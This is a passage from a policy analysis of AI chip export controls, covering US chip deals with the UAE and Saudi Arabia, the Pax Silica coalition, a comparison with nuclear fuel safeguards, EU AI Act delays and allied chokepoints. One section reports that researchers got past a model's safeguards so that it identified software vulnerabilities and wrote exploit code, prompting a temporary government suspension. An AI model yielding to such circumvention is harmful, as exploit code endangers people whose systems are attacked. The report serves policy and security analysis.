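It is also hard to know how much of the effort the controls caused. China was subsidising chipmakers long before October 2022, and its refusal of the H200 suggests that it would have promoted domestic chips even if Washington had been willing to sell. But RANE reports that the interruption of H20 supplies in 2025 made Beijing more interested in chips that no foreign government could withhold. Rhodium Group thinks that keeping China dependent on American technology was a workable strategy before October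 2022 but no longer is. Most likely, the controls accelerated a policy China already had and gave its private companies a reason to cooperate with it.

The evidence on retaliation is stronger. Chinese officials adopted American legal methods within a few years of being subject to them, and Washington suspended one of its rules almost immediately after China's October 2025 controls. Washington still imposed the rental rule a year later, so Beijing has not been able to block every new American rule by threatening to retaliate.

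How long American leverage lasts depends on whether China needs as much computing power as the United States or just enough for most purposes. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, which would leave China far behind in a race to build the most capable models. But it would also be about three to four times all the computing power China could use in autumn 2026, so for most other purposes China would have much less to fear from a threat to withhold American chips.

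## Chips in exchange for conditions

A supplier that offers a customer more chips than it could otherwise get can ask for something in return. The customer will compare the offer with its next best source of supply and allow for the risk that the chips never arrive. Call the value of the promised chips V, the value of the best alternative A, the chance that the supplier keeps its promise s, and the cost of the conditions C. Accepting makes sense when

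C < s × (V − A).

If V is 30, A is 10 and s is 0.8, the customer will accept any conditions that cost it less than 16. A rival supplier that raised A to 20 would halve that limit to 8. The supplier can deliver in instalments so that the customer still has something to gain after the first shipment.

The conditions can be unrelated to AI. The Carnegie Endowment essay mentions reporting AI incidents and protecting model weights, but also cutting ties with Huawei, ending joint exercises with China, granting military access and supporting Washington in United Nations votes. Washington has to judge the value of the chips correctly, because it could lose the deal by asking too much or give away a strategic technology for minor concessions by asking too little.

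### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE had money and electricity to offer when American companies needed both. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, while state-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. But the UAE had needed American licences for the best chips since October 2023.

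Early US demands concerned China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the UAE's leading AI company. G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft still waited a long time for export licences. Emirati sources told Carnegie's researchers that China cited the delays as evidence of American arrogance and unreliability.

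A much larger bargain followed when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW campus, the largest such project outside the United States, under a new agreement between the two governments. Press reports at the time mentioned up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE agreed to tighten its protections against chip diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about two and a half times its annual output. Some of that money would probably have gone into American assets anyway.

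In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint American and Emirati oversight. On 8 May 2026, a year after the original deal, the UAE's ambassador announced that a first batch had arrived but did not give its size.

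Two months later BIS relaxed the rules considerably. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one, including state-owned corporations and government contractors. G42 and Core42 keep their status only until 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews its approval. If G42 became an American company, the UAE would have the data centres on its territory, but its national AI champion would answer to the US government as a domestic firm, which may be the most demanding condition in the arrangement.

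### What the war with Iran changed

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 helped the UAE politically. BIS cited the country's "key role" in the American operation to justify the July rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. The UAE therefore got its chips partly in return for military and diplomatic help that was not mentioned in the 2025 bargain, and it is hard to say how much its promises about technology security contributed.

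The war also made the data centres targets. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE in March, and in April an Iranian military video mentioned Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1 GW cluster. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the UAE was replacing the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. The new plan includes underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling, and will cost more. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so the dispersed sites could be less useful for building frontier models than for running them.

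Work on the first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate continued throughout the war and was almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The National's account of its progress was less certain. The 200 MW are 4 per cent of the capacity announced in 2025, and everything beyond the 1 GW cluster is still only planned.

### Saudi Arabia

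Saudi Arabia is further behind, with far more chips announced than confirmed as delivered. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, a state-backed AI company. The licence covered about 6 per cent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain said it planned to buy. On the same visit, the crown prince raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes a further plan, announced in October 2026, to install around 27,000 chips in phases starting before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

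The US Commerce Department made Saudi Arabia's licence conditional on security and reporting requirements, but the public terms are much less detailed than the UAE's. Saudi Arabia's ties to China were an obvious concern. While American restrictions were in force, it had formed joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the developer Zhipu. The restrictions had given Saudi Arabia a reason to find an alternative to American suppliers, which improved its bargaining position when Washington was ready to sell.

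Gulf governments now worry that the scandal at Nvidia will make Washington more cautious. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expects the company to honour its contracts, with more attention to end-use checks and fewer splashy announcements.

### The American AI exports programme

Licences for the Gulf were individual deals, whereas the exports programme is meant to offer American AI to many countries at once. President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025, and Commerce launched it that October (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). Companies form consortia that offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and American officials promote the packages to foreign buyers.

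The conditions in the call for proposals, published in the Federal Register (2026), apply mainly to the sellers. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, although Commerce can make exceptions. American owners must hold at least 51 per cent of the company behind a closed model. A consortium may not include members, subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", which include China. It can use hardware from other suppliers in those countries if it discloses this, perhaps because it is hard to build electronics without any Chinese parts.

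Foreign partners complained at first that their own companies could not take part. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* argues that this exclusion made the programme less attractive. The April 2026 call for proposals partly met the objection by letting a foreign "national champion" supply the main hardware or the model in exceptional cases, but only in packages for its home country.

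Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce selected the first 33 on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the benefits as priority diplomatic support, faster export-control reviews and referrals for federal finance. A second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering a full package.

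Selection for the AI Exports Program guarantees neither an export licence nor a sale, so it gives a foreign government no right to chips. The Commerce Department favours proposals for markets where American support could determine whether buyers choose American or Chinese technology. That is a reasonable commercial aim, but it encourages generous terms, because a government trying to beat a competitor is poorly placed to ask the buyer for concessions. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals industry would have made anyway.

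### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition of governments that want more secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first meeting but joined later. Qatar and the UAE signed in January, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's signature in June. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Taiwan also takes part, but Canada and Mexico do not. Saudi Arabia was in early talks in January and was not on a list of members in June.

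The declaration is short and weakly worded. The signatories "encourage" joint projects and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, according to the text published with the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They also recognise the importance of cooperating on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology from undue influence or control. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy.

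Members may still value belonging to Pax Silica. A UAE minister quoted in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026) said that trusted-partner status would speed up American security reviews of Emirati investments. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" help in buying American AI. Washington can extend or withdraw these favours as it likes, which gives it some influence over members without binding anyone.

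On 15 November 2026, ten participants went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection and resolved to set up working groups. Five were proposed, including one on the security and resilience of super intelligence and another on policies that favour innovation.

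### Safety rules or alignment with Washington

The table compares the public terms of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What the partner accepts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE chip deal | Licence-free chips for approved buyers | Security controls, American oversight, investment in the United States | US regulation, which BIS can amend |
| Saudi chip deal | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Security and reporting requirements, investment in the United States | Conditions of an export licence |
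| American AI exports programme | A choice of packages with US government support | Packages without Chinese partners | Rules for the sellers; no guarantee for buyers |
| Pax Silica | Consultation and help with purchases and investment | Shared aims on supply chains and protection of technology | None |

None of these public terms requires a partner to test powerful models, report AI accidents or limit training runs. The July rule leaves ordinary end-use controls in place, so an approved buyer in the UAE still cannot use the chips for purposes such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft described its 2024 agreement with G42 as binding and said it covered "responsible" development of AI as well as security. This agreement comes closer to a safety rule than any other Gulf deal, but it is between two companies, with assurances to their governments.

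A partner could therefore meet every public condition and still train a dangerous model on American chips. But many of the chips in the UAE will belong to American developers, whose own safety policies would apply there. The security terms are also a useful start, because any serious safety regime would need to restrict access to the chips and prevent theft of the models.

The administration has shown little interest in going further. Thirty-five signatories, both members and other countries, endorsed a second Pax Silica statement in June 2026, and its only passage on AI rules supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's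 AI footprint*, 2026). Washington also relies largely on voluntary commitments from its own developers, so it would have trouble demanding stricter rules of other countries' developers.

### The enriched uranium bargain

The United States once made a similar offer of nuclear technology, with a clear safety condition. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment can raise that share to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use, or to about 90 per cent for bombs. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, Congress allowed exports of nuclear fuel and equipment to countries that signed a cooperation agreement. These countries promised not to make weapons with what they received, and they accepted inspections. American officials carried out the inspections at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in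 1957, gradually took over.

Three enormous American plants, built for the weapons programme, supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for power reactors outside the Soviet bloc until the early 1970s. Building an enrichment plant was difficult and American fuel was cheap, so most customers bought the fuel and accepted the inspections that came with it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Article III forbade every party to export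 nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied to it. About 190 states eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

Supplying reactors and fuel gave the United States influence over allies that depended on them. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1975, the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's reactor programme and warned of damage to the whole relationship. Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976. South Korea also relied on American troops, so fuel and reactors were only part of the pressure.

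The American position weakened because customers stopped trusting the supply. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began requiring buyers to commit about eight years before delivery. They rushed to sign, and by mid-1974 the commission had sold all its planned capacity. It stopped taking orders and gave some foreign customers only conditional contracts. The government had delayed building another plant, partly because it hoped private companies would build one. Brazil, one of the countries left uncertain of its fuel, agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany.

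European governments had begun developing alternatives before then. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that led to Urenco in 1970, and France formed Eurodif with several partners in 1973. The Soviet Union was already selling enrichment to Western Europe. But when the Americans stopped taking new orders, all three suppliers gained customers who might otherwise have stayed with the United States. Eurodif's plant began production in 1979 and eventually had about 40 per cent of the combined capacity of the three American plants.

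India's nuclear test in May 1974 persuaded Congress that the conditions on American nuclear exports were too weak. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 required customers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those that used no American material. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements. American shipments to the European Community stopped for about three months in 1978 until the Europeans agreed to talks. India refused the new safeguards, and in 1982 France took over the supply of fuel for its American-built reactors at Tarapur.

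By the mid-1980s the United States had roughly half of the non-communist uranium enrichment market, and a smaller share outside its borders. The last of its three original enrichment plants closed in 2013. Russia now has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and in 2023 it supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought.

The safeguards lasted much longer than the American monopoly. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. In 1992 they made safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a condition of supply, a rule Congress had imposed on its own in 1978.

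### Proposals to copy the bargain

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed using chip licences to spread safety rules. According to the Carnegie essay, a country that wanted American chips or model weights might have to report AI incidents, secure the weights, set up an AI safety institute and make data centres check their customers. O'Keefe wanted the conditions "narrowly tailored" to global catastrophic risks, with small amounts of computing power exempt. His 2024 plan, "Chips for Peace", added a promise to share the benefits of frontier AI, especially with states that chose not to develop it.

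Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* follows the nuclear model most closely. Each state would regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency would check whether these regimes met common standards and would also promote access to the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. Belfield proposes building up to this gradually, starting with a chip registry and random audits.

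The plan offers a small state chips it could not otherwise buy, which is a better reason to join than a promise of good behaviour by others. It also denies the chips to states that stay out. But Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge amounts of computing power. If developers could match the best models with much less, the chips would be a weaker reward, and a state outside the agreement could do more without them.

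### How far the analogy holds

Chip suppliers start from a stronger position than nuclear suppliers in one respect. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

Nuclear fuel, however, is better suited than chips to enforcing a bargain. A reactor operator replaces perhaps a third of its fuel every year or two, so a customer that breaks the rules and has no stockpile will soon have to shut its reactors down. A customer cut off from new chips keeps its old ones and falls behind only gradually. To hold its share while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would have to add each year one and a half times what it already has. A state trying to stay at the frontier is therefore about as dependent on new shipments as a reactor operator is on fuel, but a state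 content with last year's capacity can ignore the threat of a cutoff for some time.

Renting out computing power would make the arrangement more like fuel supply, but customers might demand stronger guarantees after the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

A uranium supplier can also sell reactor fuel, which is useful but needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb. The same AI chips, by contrast, can run a hospital's software or train a model that helps to design weapons. Conditions on selling them therefore have to cover how the customer uses them, and checking that is harder than weighing fuel. Inspectors who discover that uranium is missing may still recover it, but leaked model weights are practically impossible to retrieve because they can be copied.

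Whether China could serve as a second supplier depends on how many chips a customer wants. The Carnegie essay said in December 2024 that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips while it was short of them itself, and Huawei still could not meet demand in September 2026. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so matching the 35,000 licensed for G42 would take about a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. China would hardly give up that much for one customer. A country that wanted the equivalent of 2,000 H100s would need only about 0.2 per cent of that output, and Beijing might well spare it for a government it hoped to win over. Small buyers are therefore likely to be the first who can refuse American conditions, and they matter least for frontier training.

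Washington could hasten that process by repeating what it did in the 1970s. The November 2026 rule on rented computing, like the 1978 act, imposed new conditions on customers who had already bought under the old ones. No current chip deal contains an equivalent of Article IV, which recognised states' claim to peaceful technology if they kept their side of the bargain. The UAE has a regulation that BIS can amend and an approval for its main AI company that expires in April 2027. A customer in that position has good reason to keep looking for another supplier.

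Even a reliable supplier would probably lose its monopoly eventually. Nuclear safeguards survived because the new suppliers wanted them too. The Soviet Union competed with the United States to sell fuel, but it did not want more countries to have nuclear weapons, least of all West Germany. Safety conditions on chips would need similar support from China once it had enough chips to export.

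## Allies that depend on American computing power

None of the American chip deals requires the buyer to adopt particular rules on AI safety. Dependence can still affect a country's rules, because a government may drop a rule to avoid a quarrel with its supplier, or may be unable to test a model it cannot get. The European Union is a good place to look for this effect because it has a detailed AI law and buys most of its advanced chips and cloud services from American companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 per cent.

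### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, most of which are American.

A year later the EU and the United States agreed on a trade framework, in which the EU said it "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres (European Commission, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework*, 2025). At American prices in December 2026, that would pay for servers containing roughly 270,000 to 420,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The Commission had already announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so the EU was largely promising to buy chips it already wanted. The statement gives no date for the purchases, and the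 German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the framework is not legally binding.

The EU takes on more in the passage on security, where it plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". Once those requirements are in place, the United States will "endeavour to facilitate" chip exports. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that an EU official called this a key term of the agreement. The prospect of chips therefore helped change European policy on who may get the technology, but not on how developers must test it.

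In the statement, the EU also offered concessions on its laws about deforestation, carbon charges at the border and companies' supply chains, naming each law. On digital matters, the two sides promised only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU ruled out charging online services for their use of telecoms networks. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, but this is weak evidence against a bargain over AI rules, because the phrase about digital barriers is vague enough that it could cover the act.

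American pressure on the EU's AI Act became public in November 2025. The Trump administration had warned against measures that could provoke trade tensions, and the EU had been "engaging" with it on adjustments to the act, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). The reported warning concerned trade in general, not chips.

Europeans had their own reasons to want a delay. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies were worried because the technical standards and guidelines were not ready. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) reports that European technology groups lobbied for changes alongside the American ones. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) also links the proposal to the EU's wish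 to compete better with the United States and China.

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new dates, according to HaystackID, are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Parliament voted four days after Washington cut off Anthropic's models, but by then the proposal was nearly seven months old.

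The choice of rules to delay suggests that Washington was not the main influence. The delayed high-risk duties burden European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as American software companies. The rules on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, yet the EU kept the August 2026 date for its AI Office to take on its full role in enforcing them, as ComplexDiscovery points out. The amendment also added new prohibitions, according to Cooley. The delay would probably have happened without American pressure, though that pressure may have made it longer or easier to pass.

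### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic received Commerce's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Allies were not exempt, and because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses that had built the two restricted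 models into their work stopped mid-task.

The letter cited a risk that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Export-control experts doubted that Commerce had the authority to issue the letter, because the regulations had not covered remote access. Lawyers later questioned the rule on rented chips for much the same reason.

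The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is correct, the order denied allied users a capability they could still get from a Chinese developer.

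According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce did not put the order through an interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that none was required. A review might have given the State Department a chance to point out the likely effect on allies.

On 26 June the US Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. Allied governments received no such promises, although their citizens had lost the same service.

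Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### How allied governments responded

The leaders of the Group of Seven wealthy democracies were due to meet in Evian, France, three days after the letter. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset". President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the recognition that advanced models could be dangerous. He also asked Trump not to keep the technology to himself and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026).

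The European Commission objected mildly. Its spokesman accepted that serious risks could justify restrictions but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said nobody addressed the suspension "head-on" at the leaders' lunch with technology executives (POLITICO, *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). Participants talked about China and common standards instead. The EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica when the order came, and signed before the end of the month.

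Dependence probably explains some of this restraint, since a customer who wants a service back has reason to avoid offending the supplier. But European leaders shared some of the American concern about hacking and China, so they might have been restrained anyway.

Allies mostly sought better access for themselves. The G7 discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set AI rules. Canada agreed, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Mensch warned that American companies could entrench themselves abroad by owning the standards. Allied governments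 would then be adopting rules designed around models they could not easily replace, so their dependence would shape those rules without any threat from Washington.

In August the British government began assessing what losing access to American models would cost its economy. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. But companies could build nationality checks, and this protection is already weak for a model like Mythos, which is available only to approved customers.

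The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

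Britain lobbied Washington and announced in October that it had regained pre-release access to AI models. For several weeks it had been unable to carry out its testing policy fully, though the policy had not changed. Asked whether the renewed access would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

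The EU had similar trouble. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited more than three months for Mythos 5 and did not get the newer version, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The AI Act gives the EU little power over a model that a developer offers only to American organisations, because it applies to models on the European market.

### Chokepoints that belong to allies

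Dependence also runs the other way, because American chip companies need suppliers in at least four allied or partner economies.

| Supplier | What it provides | How US policy on China applies |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Through Dutch export licences, after negotiation |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and most photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits | Japanese licences for tools, after negotiation |
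| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | US rules on foreign-made memory |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chips and nearly all of their packaging | US rules on foreign-made chips |

Japan has used its position as a supplier of chipmaking materials against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The South Koreans kept their factories running and developed other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

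Washington used example, lobbying and threats to win Dutch and Japanese cooperation on China. In October 2022 it restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China, then pressed the other two governments to do the same. Both agreed in principle by the end of that year. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that September. DUV is the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV), but chipmakers can still use it to make fairly advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also rely on American parts, and Washington was preparing to use that reliance to keep even machines with little American content out of about six Chinese factories, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*.

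The Dutch widened their controls again in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* interprets this as a way to ensure that ASML applied for licences in The Hague rather than Washington. When BIS extended its own rules to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. In return for accepting much of the American policy, the Dutch kept the authority to administer it.

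American companies may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

### What the MATCH Act would demand

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would close that gap. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine to anyone in China. Suppliers would also need licences to sell equipment or spare parts to five named Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) or to service their machines, and Commerce would deny applications by default. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the restrictions would automatically cover the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, including any created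 later.

The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, Commerce would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one in late August.

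The ban on servicing would do damage soonest. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. He also argues that the bill would make China develop competing machines faster. ASML has a financial interest in making that argument, but China's response to the chip controls makes it believable.

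The Dutch government calls such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complains that Washington wants to stop European machine sales while American companies sell AI chips to China. Both objections appear in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The administration has no good answer to Groothuis because it licensed the H200, but the bill's supporters in Congress have a better one because they generally want to restrict those chips too.

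Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on stopping the bill. Eight days later, the bill's supporters secured the last committee chairman's consent to include it in the annual defence bill.

The Netherlands could threaten in return to delay ASML's exports to factories that make American companies' chips. An ASML subsidiary makes the light sources for EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could respond by withholding them. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for defence. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted in Freedom Bunker, observes that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China. The Dutch therefore have less reason to share American policy on China, but their need for American help against Russia gives them more reason to avoid a rupture over it.

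These allies have so far used their chokepoints mainly to protect sales and keep control of licensing. None is known to have used one to bargain over rules for AI.

### Building capacity at home

Woodward and Rogoyski compare allies' dependence on American computing power with their earlier dependence on American satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia and China built or revived theirs, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

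A country that wants a national alternative in AI has to keep paying for it. Britain plans to spend £1.1 billion (about $1.4 billion) on computing equipment and has a separate sovereign AI fund of £500 million. If all £1.1 billion went on B300 servers at American prices, with nothing spent on buildings, electricity or staff, it would buy about 9,000 to 15,000 chips, equivalent to 23,000 to 36,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models, about every 100 days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of working at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a cluster that Britain bought only once would soon fall behind.

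A country therefore gets more from its spending on domestic capacity by running and adapting models than by trying to match the leading American developers. Britain's Council for Science and Technology takes roughly this view. It warned the government that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology, and recommended keeping access to the best foreign models while exploring a publicly governed British one, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). Such a model could keep essential services running during a cut-off, although its chips would still come from American designers.

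### Sharing infrastructure

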